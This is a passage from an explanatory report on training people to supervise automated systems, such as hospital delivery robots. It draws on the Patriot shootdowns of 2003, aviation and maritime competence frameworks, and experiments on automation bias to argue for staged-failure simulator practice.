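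The method classifies a system by whether it is running autonomously and whether it is inside its operating limits. This gives four states, and the developer examines how each possible move between them could go wrong. A system should never switch from human control to autonomous operation while outside its limits. If it goes outside them while running autonomously, the risk rises. According to the guidance, a handover to a person should be safe if it succeeds "within appropriate time", though that condition accounts for most of the difficulty.

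Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a ship that steers itself where a channel is wide enough. If the ship keeps control as the channel narrows, it may enter water it can't handle. If it gives up control in a wide channel, where the crew has no reason to expect it, nobody may be ready to take over. The developer therefore has to show that the system recognizes its limits neither too late nor too early, and that it won't switch rapidly back and forth when conditions are close to those limits.

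Reaction time is a poor guide to how long a handover takes. The guidance cites experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. It warns of the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, and that confusion over who has control is dangerous in itself. It also warns that a person who misunderstands what the system is doing may override it when it is behaving safely. If the hospital trains its supervisors to press stop whenever they are in doubt, one of them will eventually stop a robot in a fire doorway.

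When no person can take over in time, the developer needs another way to keep risk to a minimum, and for a hospital robot that usually means stopping. But a robot has to detect a problem before it can stop or hand over. If it fails to detect a person in an ordinary dry corridor, it is still within its operating limits, so nothing triggers a change of state and it keeps running autonomously. SACE has a separate stage in which the developer must identify such failures and find other protections. The guidance also concentrates on one system at a time, so the hospital would have to work out what happens when several robots need the same supervisor.

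### Counting the robots' collisions

One silent failure every 10 days is 36.5 a year. If one in ten causes a collision, the hospital can expect 3.65 collisions a year, some of them with frail patients.

| Protection | Collisions a year |
|---|---|
| None | 3.65 |
| A supervisor who catches half of the failures | About 1.8 |
| An independent stopping device that works 95% of the time | About 0.18 |
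| Both | About 0.09 |

Catching half is very optimistic, because a supervisor who is busy with requests half the time would have to catch every failure in the other half. Suppose a free supervisor checks each robot's camera for one second, returning to the same robot every 20 seconds. The supervisor needs the last two of the five seconds before a collision to react, which leaves three in which a glance could help. Three seconds out of 20 is 15%, and the supervisor is free only half the time, so they would catch about 7.5% of failures. That leaves roughly 3.4 collisions a year.

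Even the 7.5% figure holds only if a one-second glance is enough to tell that a robot isn't going to brake, and if failures are no more common when the supervisor is busy. However, more trips probably mean both more failures and more requests. Training might help the supervisor recognize a robot in trouble, but it can't enable them to watch 20 cameras at once.

The 95% figure for the device also needs evidence, but this is much easier to get. If the device stops the robot in all of 59 realistic trials with a dummy, the testers can be about 95% confident that it works at least 95% of the time. A technician could run those trials in a day or two. The supervisor's catch rate is harder to measure in service because silent failures are rare and most go unnoticed.

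The device also has to be independent of whatever failed. A short-range sensor wired directly to the brakes could stop a robot whose camera had missed someone, but a second program using the same camera would probably miss the same person. If a shared weakness disabled the device in one of every five silent failures, collisions would rise from 0.18 to about 0.9 a year.

With an independent device in place, a supervisor who catches 7.5% of failures reduces the total only from 0.18 to 0.17. The hospital still needs that supervisor to answer requests, clear the corridors in a fire and get help to anyone a robot hits.

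Someone also has to decide whether one collision every five or six years is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who decide are often not the ones who bear the risk, and they want developers to record and communicate the reasons for these decisions. Here the developer and the hospital would be deciding on a risk that patients in the corridor would bear.

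## Working out what a supervisor must be able to do

Course designers need to know how well supervisors must do each task and how much practice they need. A list of duties doesn't show this, so an analyst carries out a training needs analysis. The analyst lists the supervisor's tasks, breaks each one into what the supervisor must notice, decide and do, and rates the tasks. For each task worth training, the analyst then writes an objective and chooses where to teach it.

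### Listing and rating the tasks

The list should cover normal operation, emergencies, and degraded operation, when part of the system has failed and the rest carries on. People who already do the job can describe the normal tasks well but may never have faced an emergency, so the analyst also needs incident reports from similar systems and the developer's record of failures. At the hospital, the analyst needs the safety file in which the developer recorded the silent failures.

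Breaking a task down often exposes a gap in what the supervisor knows. When a hospital's fire alarm sounds, for example, the supervisor has to decide which robots are on an escape route, or heading for one, and send them somewhere harmless. This requires knowing the escape routes, which the robot developer's manual won't contain, so the hospital has to teach the routes or show them on the supervisor's screen.

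Military trainers often rate tasks by difficulty, importance and frequency. In this table, the frequencies of the requests and of the missed person follow from the fleet's figures, and everything else is a guess.

| Task | Times per supervisor in 50 days | Difficulty | Harm if done badly | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a request for help | 4,000 | Low | Usually a delay | Short introduction, then the job itself |
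| Hand over to a colleague | 10 or more | Low | Moderate | Checklist and coaching |
| Deal with a lost connection to all robots | Less than 1 | Moderate | Moderate | Simulator |
| Recognize that a robot has missed a person | 1, probably unnoticed | High | Severe | Simulator, repeatedly |
| Clear the corridors in a fire | Almost none | High | Severe | Simulator and fire drills, repeatedly |

Frequency is the rating that analysts most easily misuse. If the hospital divided a 40-hour course between requests and missed people according to how often each occurs, missed people would get 36 seconds. Multiplying the ratings together only makes the problem harder to see. On five-point scales, answering requests might score 5 for frequency and 2 for importance, for a product of 10, while a missed person might score 1 and 5, for a product of 5. The task where a mistake could injure a patient would then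 get half the priority of the one where a mistake could delay some linen.

A task's frequency is better treated as a measure of how much practice the job provides. A supervisor who answers 400 requests a shift will soon be good at it with little formal training. Fires are too rare for supervisors to learn to clear corridors on the job, so the course has to supply all the practice and give that task more time. But a rare task with trivial consequences, such as changing the language on the screen, needs only an instruction card.

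### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot crews trained mainly on routine work. Patriot's radar and software detect and classify aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews how MANPRINT, the Army's program for fitting equipment to soldiers, dealt with the system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units made 11 engagements. In nine, they successfully engaged ballistic missiles. In the other two, they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

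The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide. Afterwards, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), commanders kept the launchers on standby because they wanted a second look before any further shot. Radar interference then produced a track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A battalion tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to look for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

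In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the crews had come to place "absolute trust in automation". The researchers spent months reading the inquiry documents, interviewing specialists and watching crews train. Hawley reports that earlier tests had revealed the misclassification problem, but the information never reached operator training. Instructors taught crews to fight air battles much as they taught them to set up the equipment. An Army board of inquiry criticized the emphasis on "rote drills" over judgment. Evaluators scored crews on the same drills, so the crews and their commanders took good scores to mean the crews were ready for combat.

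A needs analysis that included known failures would have produced at least two training objectives that the drills missed. Supervisors needed to question a classification that didn't fit the other evidence, and to know what a change in launcher status would do in automatic mode. The tactical director either didn't know what it would do or forgot under pressure.

Training was only part of the cause. The software misclassified aircraft, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision. Even a well-trained crew might not have saved the Tornado in under 10 seconds. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and had some reason to feel vindicated, but others reached similar conclusions. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

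The Army was slow to change. Its developers and testers had often dismissed problems with human performance as training issues to fix later, and Hawley found that most were never addressed. When a unit prepared to test new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006, it completed its training events without meeting its performance objectives. Friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too frequent during the test.

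By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and was teaching crews how to check a classification. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes one of the other tools it tried, a desktop module on launch decisions for less experienced crews. But according to Hawley, the Army had not made training substantially longer, and crews still made similar errors when a test departed from its script. Hawley had also come to doubt that anyone knew what "adequately trained" meant for a job like this, and said it was unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. That may be too pessimistic for slower systems, where a supervisor has minutes to think.

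### What a supervisor needs

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen divided operators' work into three kinds, which Hawley and colleagues apply to supervisors. Skill-based work is smooth and automatic, like typing a familiar command. In rule-based work, the operator recognizes a situation and applies a stored rule. In knowledge-based work, no rule fits, so the operator has to reason from an understanding of the system. Automation takes over much of the skill-based and rule-based work, so a larger share of the supervisor's work is knowledge-based. The Patriot drills taught crews to follow rules, although the hardest part of their job was recognizing when the rules didn't fit.

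To reason about a system, supervisors need a working understanding of how it senses and decides. For example, they need to know that a robot relies on a camera and may miss a patient in a white gown against a white wall, but they don't need to understand the mathematics of its vision software. They also need operating limits they can check from their desks. A limit such as "dry floors only" is little use to a supervisor who can't see whether a floor is wet, unless cleaners report when they mop.

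Hawley and colleagues repeat earlier advice that training should cover how reliable the automation is, what makes it fail, and how the circumstances of use affect it. The way an instructor expresses reliability probably matters. One silent failure in 12,000 trips sounds like something that will never happen, but in a fleet that makes 1,200 trips a day it means about one every 10 days, which sounds like something to watch for.

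The analyst should go through the developer's list of known failures and write down what each one looks like on the supervisor's screen, even if the entry is "nothing unusual". For example, an engineer might list a "false negative in person detection". To the supervisor, this looks like a robot traveling at its usual speed, with a normal status display and a person in front of it.

Supervisors must also learn when to leave the system alone. Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary in a mass missile attack, and air-defense operators who distrust the automation could be overwhelmed in one. A hospital supervisor who stops robots at every doubt and is usually wrong may start to ignore those doubts. Training therefore has to include cases where the right response is to watch and do nothing.

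The list should also include handover and communication. A supervisor coming on duty needs to know which robots are stuck, which corridors are closed and what the last supervisor was worried about. The order to bring the Patriot launchers "to ready" shows why people need agreed phrases for critical commands, since it had an effect on the machine that the director did not intend.

Finally, supervisors need enough manual skill to do any task they may have to take over. For an airline pilot, this includes landing the aircraft. Someone who supervises hospital robots may only have to drive a stopped robot out of a doorway by remote control, which takes far less skill, but they still have to get it right the first time.

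### Competence lists for pilots, ship operators and aviation AI

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air transport, treats managing an airliner's flight path as two competences, one using automation and one by hand. For the first, instructors look at whether pilots choose a level of automation that suits the workload, notice when the automation changes mode by itself and catch deviations from the intended path. Communication, workload management and situation awareness are separate competences. The list is useful because instructors can observe the behavior it describes. For example, a pilot who says "the autopilot has changed mode" shows that they noticed the change.

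Maritime UK's *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* covers people who operate uncrewed ships, known as maritime autonomous surface ships or MASS. Version 7 sets out competences at three levels: support, operational and management. Trainees at every level must also complete a documented period of practical training under the close supervision of qualified operators. At the operational level, they must be able to:

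- state what intervention is possible for each autonomous or remotely operated system, and how to start it;
- judge the state of the sea from camera images;
- carry out a vessel handover according to company procedures;
- respond to lost communications, a cyberattack or an operator who becomes incapacitated;
- show that they understand the limits of AI in decisions about avoiding collisions.

Managers must also be able to deal with a loss of control during a handover and have a process for checking information from AI. Few other lists fit remote supervision so closely. A hospital could adapt much of it by changing the parts about the sea to cover corridors.

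The weakness of the operator tables is that they set no time limits and don't say how well an operator must perform. They have one column for the competence and another for knowledge and skills, and many entries begin with "understand", "describe" or "identify". The international tables for seafarers on conventional ships add columns on how to demonstrate each competence and how to judge it. Most of the emergencies in the operator tables are events that someone will notice, such as a fire or a lost connection. The entry on the limits of AI comes closest to covering a silent failure, but an operator could satisfy it by explaining the limits without spotting a ship that the software had missed.

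The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on rules for AI across aviation. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In a September summary for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes human oversight as a "clear and workable human role, including training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery". It also suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, a question a company could hardly answer without analyzing the supervisor's tasks.

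These are headings for a competence list, and a trainer would still have to fill in the skills. In slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller similarly lists a "competency gap", the "risk of de-skilling" and the need to adapt training to AI, without naming particular skills. Competences for particular jobs would fit better in EASA's second proposal, meant to apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA would issue it in 2026, but as of September 10, 2026, Ryan described it as still to come. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses, so the second may well slip into 2027.

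The first proposal also leaves out some of the supervisors who most need a list, because it covers only AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them. EASA puts systems that run with little or no real-time human intervention in a separate category, advanced automation, which it began to explore in a draft guidance paper in June 2026. Supervising 20 largely independent machines from another room is closer to that category.

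For now, the hospital would do best to take its topics from the ship operators' list and describe each as behavior an instructor can observe, the way the airline list does. It would have to set the performance standards itself.

### Writing one objective in full

A training objective states what the trainee must do, under what conditions, and how well. "Understand the limits of person detection" specifies none of these, so two instructors could disagree about whether a trainee had met it.

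Suppose a robot traveling at one meter a second normally starts to slow down three meters from a person. If it passes that point at full speed, the supervisor has three seconds before a collision. If the robot takes half a second to stop, the supervisor must press the stop button within 1.5 seconds to leave a one-second margin.

| Part | Objective: recognize that a robot has not registered a person |
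|---|---|
| Conditions | At the usual desk, during simulated shifts with 20 robots and 40 requests an hour. The supervisor has the robot's camera view open. No alarm sounds, and nobody has told the supervisor when to expect a failure. |
| Action | Press stop for that robot, ask nearby staff to check on the person, and report the failure. |
| Time limit | Press stop within 1.5 seconds of the robot passing the three-meter point at full speed. |
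| Pass standard | Stop the robot in time in at least 18 of 20 failures, spread over several sessions. Wrongly stop no more than 2 of 40 robots that are slowing normally. |

The pass marks are placeholders, which the hospital would have to justify when it designs the test. Without the limit on wrong stops, a trainee who stopped every robot near a person would pass. Even 2 in 40 may be too generous. If each trip involved one person in the robot's path and the supervisor could watch every trip, a 5% error rate would mean 600 needless stops for every real failure, or six an hour. The hospital could tolerate that if the supervisor could restart a robot by pressing a button, but not if each stop blocked a bed on its way to surgery.

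Meeting this objective would achieve little, because it applies only when the supervisor has the right camera view open. With one second to spare instead of the three assumed earlier, a supervisor scanning all 20 cameras would catch about 2.5% of silent failures rather than 7.5%. Even a supervisor who never made a mistake would catch only about one a year across the whole hospital. The training is still worth giving, because it teaches supervisors that these failures exist and that they should report any they see.

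The conditions of each task determine where to train supervisors for it. Instructors can explain how the camera works in a classroom. New supervisors can learn to answer requests on the job, with a colleague beside them, because mistakes do little harm and they get plenty of practice. Training for the missed person requires a simulator, since the hospital can't put patients in front of robots and a trainee might wait 50 days for a real failure. A simple simulator would do, such as recorded camera footage on the normal screens, provided it reproduces the cues and the time pressure. Its main limitation, as Hawley and colleagues point out, is that it can't include faults nobody knows about.

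They also suggest an order for learning Sheridan's five tasks. Operators would first learn to monitor and intervene, then to instruct the system and learn from its behavior, and finally to plan, with time on the job after each stage. At the hospital, a new supervisor would answer requests and stop robots for some weeks before changing any routes.

### Selecting supervisors

Deployers have to decide whether supervisors must first qualify to do the task by hand. One reason to require this is that supervisors may need to take over. Another, from a 1980 argument that Hawley and colleagues cite, is that operators need some basis for judging how well automation is doing, so training will often have to start with manual operation. For example, a pilot who has landed in a crosswind can tell when an autopilot is handling such a landing badly.

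Qualifying supervisors to do the job manually is expensive and may be irrelevant to their work, as with California's license requirement for remote assistants. Some systems have no manual version of the job to learn.

Supervisors should first qualify to do the task manually if they may have to take over a running process that can't safely pause, or if only someone who can do the task could tell whether the machine is doing it well. Both conditions apply to airline pilots and to clinicians who supervise automated anesthesia. Operators of uncrewed ships fall in between, because a ship can sometimes stop but may drift into danger. Maritime UK expects these operators to maneuver vessels with different kinds of propulsion and to show "hand-camera-eye co-ordination", a manual skill specific to remote work.

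The hospital's supervisors don't need to have been porters, because the robots can stop and anyone can see that a person is in the way. A few shifts in the corridors would still help them learn where beds queue and which doors stick. They should also practice driving a robot remotely until they can clear a doorway without help.

Choosing good people achieves little if they soon leave the role. Before the 2003 shootdowns, the Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key Patriot crew positions. In 2017 Hawley found that crews still didn't stay in hands-on roles long enough to become truly proficient.

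Giving candidates an hour of the real work in the simulator is a better selection method than looking for people who are naturally vigilant, because even highly motivated people struggle to watch a quiet screen for long. During that hour, requests arrive at the normal rate and a few robots fail to slow down. Candidates won't meet the full standard without training, but the hospital can see who keeps checking the other robots while answering requests, and who is willing to stop a robot without asking permission.

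## Teaching supervisors to notice and handle failures

The easiest way to prepare supervisors for failures is to tell them that the system sometimes fails and that they should keep checking it. It takes more work to stage failures in a simulator, where trainees can miss a few and find out what they missed. In experiments, staged failures have worked considerably better than warnings, but mainly against the kind of failure the trainees had practiced.

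### Being warned and having practiced

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared the two methods. They had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and excluded one who didn't follow the procedure. The system regulated the cabin air automatically, but occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, displayed a diagnosis and listed the repair steps. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each of which stayed visible for 10 seconds. They also had to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol that appeared at random, so checking competed with other work.

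In the first four-hour session, the students learned to find and manage faults by hand. In the second session, they practiced with the aid on ten faults. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the warned group, the aid worked perfectly throughout practice. For the other half, the practiced group, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter made sure afterwards that they knew about both misses.

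Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled most of them correctly, but it raised no alarm for the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Warned group | Practiced group |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute before a fault, with no alarm showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the 10th fault (no alarm) | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the 13th fault (no alarm) | 22.2% | 18.2% |
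| Followed the wrong diagnosis of the 14th fault | About 74% | About 74% |

The gap at the 10th fault is large, but it is probably the difference between eight students out of ten and two out of eleven. By the 13th fault it had almost closed. The warned group seems to have learned from a single failure during the test what it had not learned from the warning. In a hospital, that first failure would involve a patient, so there is good reason for supervisors to experience it in a simulator instead.

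Practice with missing alarms taught students to distrust the alarm, but they still trusted the diagnoses, and the practice did nothing to protect them from the wrong one. The comparison at the 14th fault is slightly imperfect because the warned group had also experienced two missing alarms by then. The first nine faults provide better evidence because the groups' experience still differed. Over those faults, both groups checked about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm each diagnosis.

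Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable that people distrust only the part of a system that has failed. However, this means trainers have to stage failures of every automated function.

In a companion experiment, also with 24 participants, the same laboratory had the aid give some trainees wrong diagnoses during training. They cross-checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told that the aid might fail, but they checked no more than the others when the aid showed no fault. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that a wrong diagnosis misled 21% of participants in this experiment, against 75% in the one with missing alarms. Because the results of two such similar experiments differ so much, neither figure is a good guide to how often a working supervisor would be wrong.

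The samples were tiny, and the participants were students who had known the system for a few hours. They took the test the same day they practiced with the aid, so the results can't show whether the benefit lasts for months.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If that were literally true, a hospital would have no reason to buy a simulator to train staff against this bias.

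The claim is surprising, because one of the review's two authors, Dietrich Manzey, had helped run the Berlin experiments. The evidence by then was mixed. In 2000, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. In Berlin, staged failures made students check more, but most students in one experiment still followed a wrong diagnosis. The claim is reasonable if "prevented" means "eliminated", but wrong if it means that training makes no difference.

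Manzey's group published stronger evidence of a benefit in the same year. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) tested 88 engineering students on a newer version of the simulation. All had passed a test of finding faults by hand and had heard the usual warning. The aid gave each student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Half had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

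| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Misled, no earlier failure | Misled, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

One early failure cut the number of misled students by more than three-quarters, but nearly all of the benefit came from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the failure. Among those who had seen 20, two students with an early failure were misled, compared with three without one. These numbers are too small to show whether the protection was wearing off. The results for checking are more encouraging. Among students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, those with an early failure checked 97.4% of the relevant readings, compared with 92.0% for the rest, and the gap persisted through two hours of work.

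The researchers also asked the 11 misled students what they had seen. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened every one, but four of them couldn't correctly recall what the readings showed. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Only one student followed the aid despite knowing that the evidence contradicted it.

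An instructor who only checks that trainees open the right camera will give positive feedback to someone who opens it but takes nothing in. It would be better to freeze the simulation occasionally and ask trainees what the camera showed.

A later experiment left a week between training and testing. Some operators trained with automation that sometimes misdiagnosed faults, others with automation that sometimes missed them. In a three-hour test, those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, which fits the Berlin results. Wrong diagnoses also caused far more errors than missed faults did. If that holds for other systems, courses that cover only missed faults leave out the kind of failure that causes more errors.

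### Professionals who had already had some training

Most of this evidence comes from students, and professionals might be harder to mislead. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 certified airport screeners and analyzed data from 99 of them. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, while a simulated explosives detector drew red frames around suspected bombs. The detector found 75% of the bombs. For some screeners, it also framed harmless objects in bags that had a gun or knife elsewhere.

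The researchers told the screeners how often the detector was right, warned them that the frame could be in the wrong place, and gave them 66 practice images with feedback. Screeners still missed more knives when the frame was away from the knife. This is weak evidence against training, because only four of the practice images contained knives. If the detector misplaced its frame as often in practice as in the test, each screener in the worst-affected group had practiced on only about two knives with a misplaced frame.

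Huegli and colleagues suggest either sending any bag with an alarm straight to a second inspection or giving screeners clear instructions. The first option is better because it doesn't depend on the screener resisting the frame's influence.

Doctors did no better with a chatbot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

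Doctors who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had none. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The recommendations were optional, but about 70% of the doctors used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The errors probably lowered scores on the three flawed cases by more than the overall difference, since both groups received the same recommendations for the other three.

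The trial can't show what the course achieved, because every doctor had taken it. Untrained doctors might have done worse. But a large problem remained after 20 hours of teaching about AI, so a hospital shouldn't accept a certificate from such a course as evidence that someone can catch a machine's mistakes.

Knowing the subject helps somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. Wrong AI suggestions misled both groups, but tutors followed fewer of them overall. Tutors had no significant advantage when the suggestion came with only a written explanation. This exception may be noise, because they kept their advantage when the explanation came with highlighted text.

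A hospital should spend most of its supervisor training budget on practice with staged failures. This method has the best evidence, while people given warnings, published error rates or general courses on AI have remained easy to mislead. A trial that randomly assigned working supervisors to this practice, then followed them on the job, would be more useful than another experiment with students.

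### Surprise

Airline pilots have practiced emergencies in simulators for decades, but the practice doesn't always transfer to a real flight. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2015) describes a 2013 study in which NASA psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those from training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar forms.

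In a routine drill, pilots know what is coming and when, so they practice responding to a failure but not first working out what has gone wrong. The Patriot crews' rote drills had much the same defect. Casner advised instructors to vary the emergencies pilots face and "sometimes take them by surprise".

A Dutch simulator experiment in 2018 tested that advice on 20 airline pilots. They flew a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of them hadn't flown professionally. When one engine fails, the other pushes the aircraft to one side, and below about 80 knots the pilot can no longer correct this with the controls. Each pilot practiced engine and rudder failures in 14 short runs, about 30 minutes in all.

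Ten of the pilots practiced nearly identical runs in blocks, and the instructors told them beforehand what would fail and how to respond. For the other ten, the instructors mixed up the order and varied the wind and the timing of the failures. These pilots learned what had failed and how to respond only after their first attempt in each pair of runs.

The final test took place at an unfamiliar airport. One engine gradually lost most of its power, and later the rudder became much less effective. Nine of ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of ten with predictable practice. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group reacted to the loss of control by adding power, which made it worse.

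During practice in this experiment, the pilots with varied runs took longer to identify the failures, so an instructor who judged the training by how well the pilots performed then would have chosen the worse course.

Both groups also faced a surprise that neither had practiced, a false airspeed reading, and handled it about equally well. Varied practice had helped pilots recognize uneven engine power in new circumstances, but there was no sign that it had made them better at handling surprises in general. The groups were small and were tested shortly after the practice, but the finding is consistent with the Berlin result, where practice with one kind of failure didn't carry over to another.

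*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (2023), which covers startle and surprise in aviation, also favors varied and unexpected scenarios, and suggests that they may weaken the fear that worsens a startled pilot's reaction. Fear is probably less of a problem for a supervisor at a desk who can press stop, and who is more likely to struggle because nothing startling happens.

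In the hospital, variation means changing any detail that could accidentally reveal a staged failure. If every staged failure involves a patient in a white gown in the same corridor, trainees will learn to watch that corridor. The person involved should sometimes be a child, a porter bending down or someone in a wheelchair, and the robot should sometimes have just asked for help and received it.

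### Learning to distrust a good system

A supervisor who has spent a day watching robots fail may expect failures everywhere and stop robots needlessly. These stops delay medicines and linen, and may annoy colleagues enough that they no longer report real problems.

Rejecting correct advice is also a common error. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) is a field study of 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for quiz questions. In 46 of them (14.6%), the student ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly.

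The effect of a staged failure depends on its type. Trainees learn from missing alarms to look around when the system is quiet. From false alarms, they can learn to ignore alarms, which Huegli and colleagues describe as a well-researched "cry wolf" effect. A course that stages dozens of false alarms to keep trainees alert could easily make them less responsive. Courses should include some false alarms so that trainees learn to check, but in roughly the proportion that the real system produces.

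In the Berlin experiments, Reichenbach and colleagues found that one wrong diagnosis sharply lowered students' trust in the aid, and that it took about 20 correct ones to restore it. Meanwhile the students kept checking more of the readings without taking measurably longer over each diagnosis, which suggests that a little distrust need not slow people down much. But they had met only one early failure. Nobody in these experiments experienced 20 failures in a day, which could have a quite different effect.

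One remedy is to tell trainees the true failure rate and say plainly that failures are far more common in the simulator than in the real fleet. This is honest and adds no expense, but it isn't enough, since the airport screeners knew their detector's error rates and were still misled.

The rate can also appear on the screen during work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a randomized trial of such a display with 72 doctors trained in AI who used ChatGPT-5.1. According to the trial registry DecenTrialz, the display combined the model's general accuracy with a color-coded confidence signal for each case. A hospital should be careful about copying the colors, because failing to detect someone would not lower a robot's confidence, and its signal would probably be green when a warning was most needed.

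The other remedy is to have trainees practice leaving the system alone. This practice includes some stretches in which nothing fails, and trainees get feedback when they press stop unnecessarily. The support for this remedy comes more from reasoning than from experiments.

### A one-day course for the robot supervisors

The course assumes that each robot's request for help arrives with a suggested answer, which may be wrong. For example, a robot might stop for an obstacle, and the screen might show "Path clear: continue" while a patient's drip stand is still in front of the wheels. The hospital therefore has to stage failures of both person detection and the suggested answers, since either can mislead a supervisor. It also has to stage the rare emergencies.

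| Staged event | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A robot doesn't slow for a person, with its camera view already open | 12 | Supervisors rarely see this at work, and it can take many forms |
| A robot slows late but stops normally | 24 | Trainees have to learn when to leave a robot alone |
| A suggested answer is wrong | 6 of 60 requests | Practice with missed people won't protect against this |
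| A robot misses a person somewhere in the fleet during a simulated shift | 2 | Trainees learn that a quiet screen doesn't mean all is well |
| The connection to all the robots fails | 2 | It happens less than once in 50 days |
| A fire alarm sounds | 2 | It almost never happens, and mistakes could block an escape route |

That makes 24 failures and emergencies in one day. These numbers are judgments, because no experiment has established how many are enough. In Berlin, two missing alarms were enough to change students' behavior, but the students only had to learn that the alarm could fail. The hospital's supervisors also have to recognize a subtle visual cue within 1.5 seconds. Twelve examples allow four settings with three variations of each.

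The day begins with an hour on how the robots detect people, what each known failure looks like on the screen and how often it happens. In the second hour, trainees answer requests, stop robots and drive one remotely while everything is working. They need to know what normal operation looks like before they deal with failures, just as the Berlin students learned to manage the life-support system by hand before they used the aid.

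The third hour is a drill with the 12 missed people and the 24 normal stops in random order. The trainee presses stop or does nothing, and then sees what happened. In the second half, the trainee also answers requests, to practice dividing attention as the real job requires. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention.

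In the fourth hour, the instructor announces a fire and a lost connection and talks the trainee through each. A second fire and a second lost connection come later, without warning. These should differ from the rehearsed versions, perhaps with the fire in another wing and a robot already stuck in a doorway.

The rest of the day consists of three half-hour simulated shifts at the normal pace of 40 requests an hour, each followed by 20 minutes of replay and questions. The wrong suggestions should appear during these shifts. After some requests, the instructor freezes the screen and asks what the camera showed. The instructor also does this after correct answers, so that supervisors can't take the question as a sign of a failure.

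Trainees are more or less expected to overlook the two missed people in these shifts, since one supervisor can't watch 20 cameras. The instructor should say so during the replay, because a trainee who thinks they have failed may spend the next month staring at cameras and neglecting requests. Trainees should learn that a nurse who reports such a failure is probably right.

Two failures in the three shifts' 180 trips is a rate of one in 90, more than 130 times the true rate of one in 12,000. At the true rate, the hospital would need about 200 hours of simulation to produce two failures. Trainees should hear both rates before they go home.

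One of the three shifts should contain no failures, and the instructor shouldn't reveal which. During that half hour, the trainee has to answer 20 requests, accept 20 correct suggestions and let 60 trips finish without stopping any needlessly. The hospital has only five supervisors, and they will compare notes, so it should vary when the failure-free shift occurs and change the scripts for each person.

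## Testing supervisors and maintaining their skills

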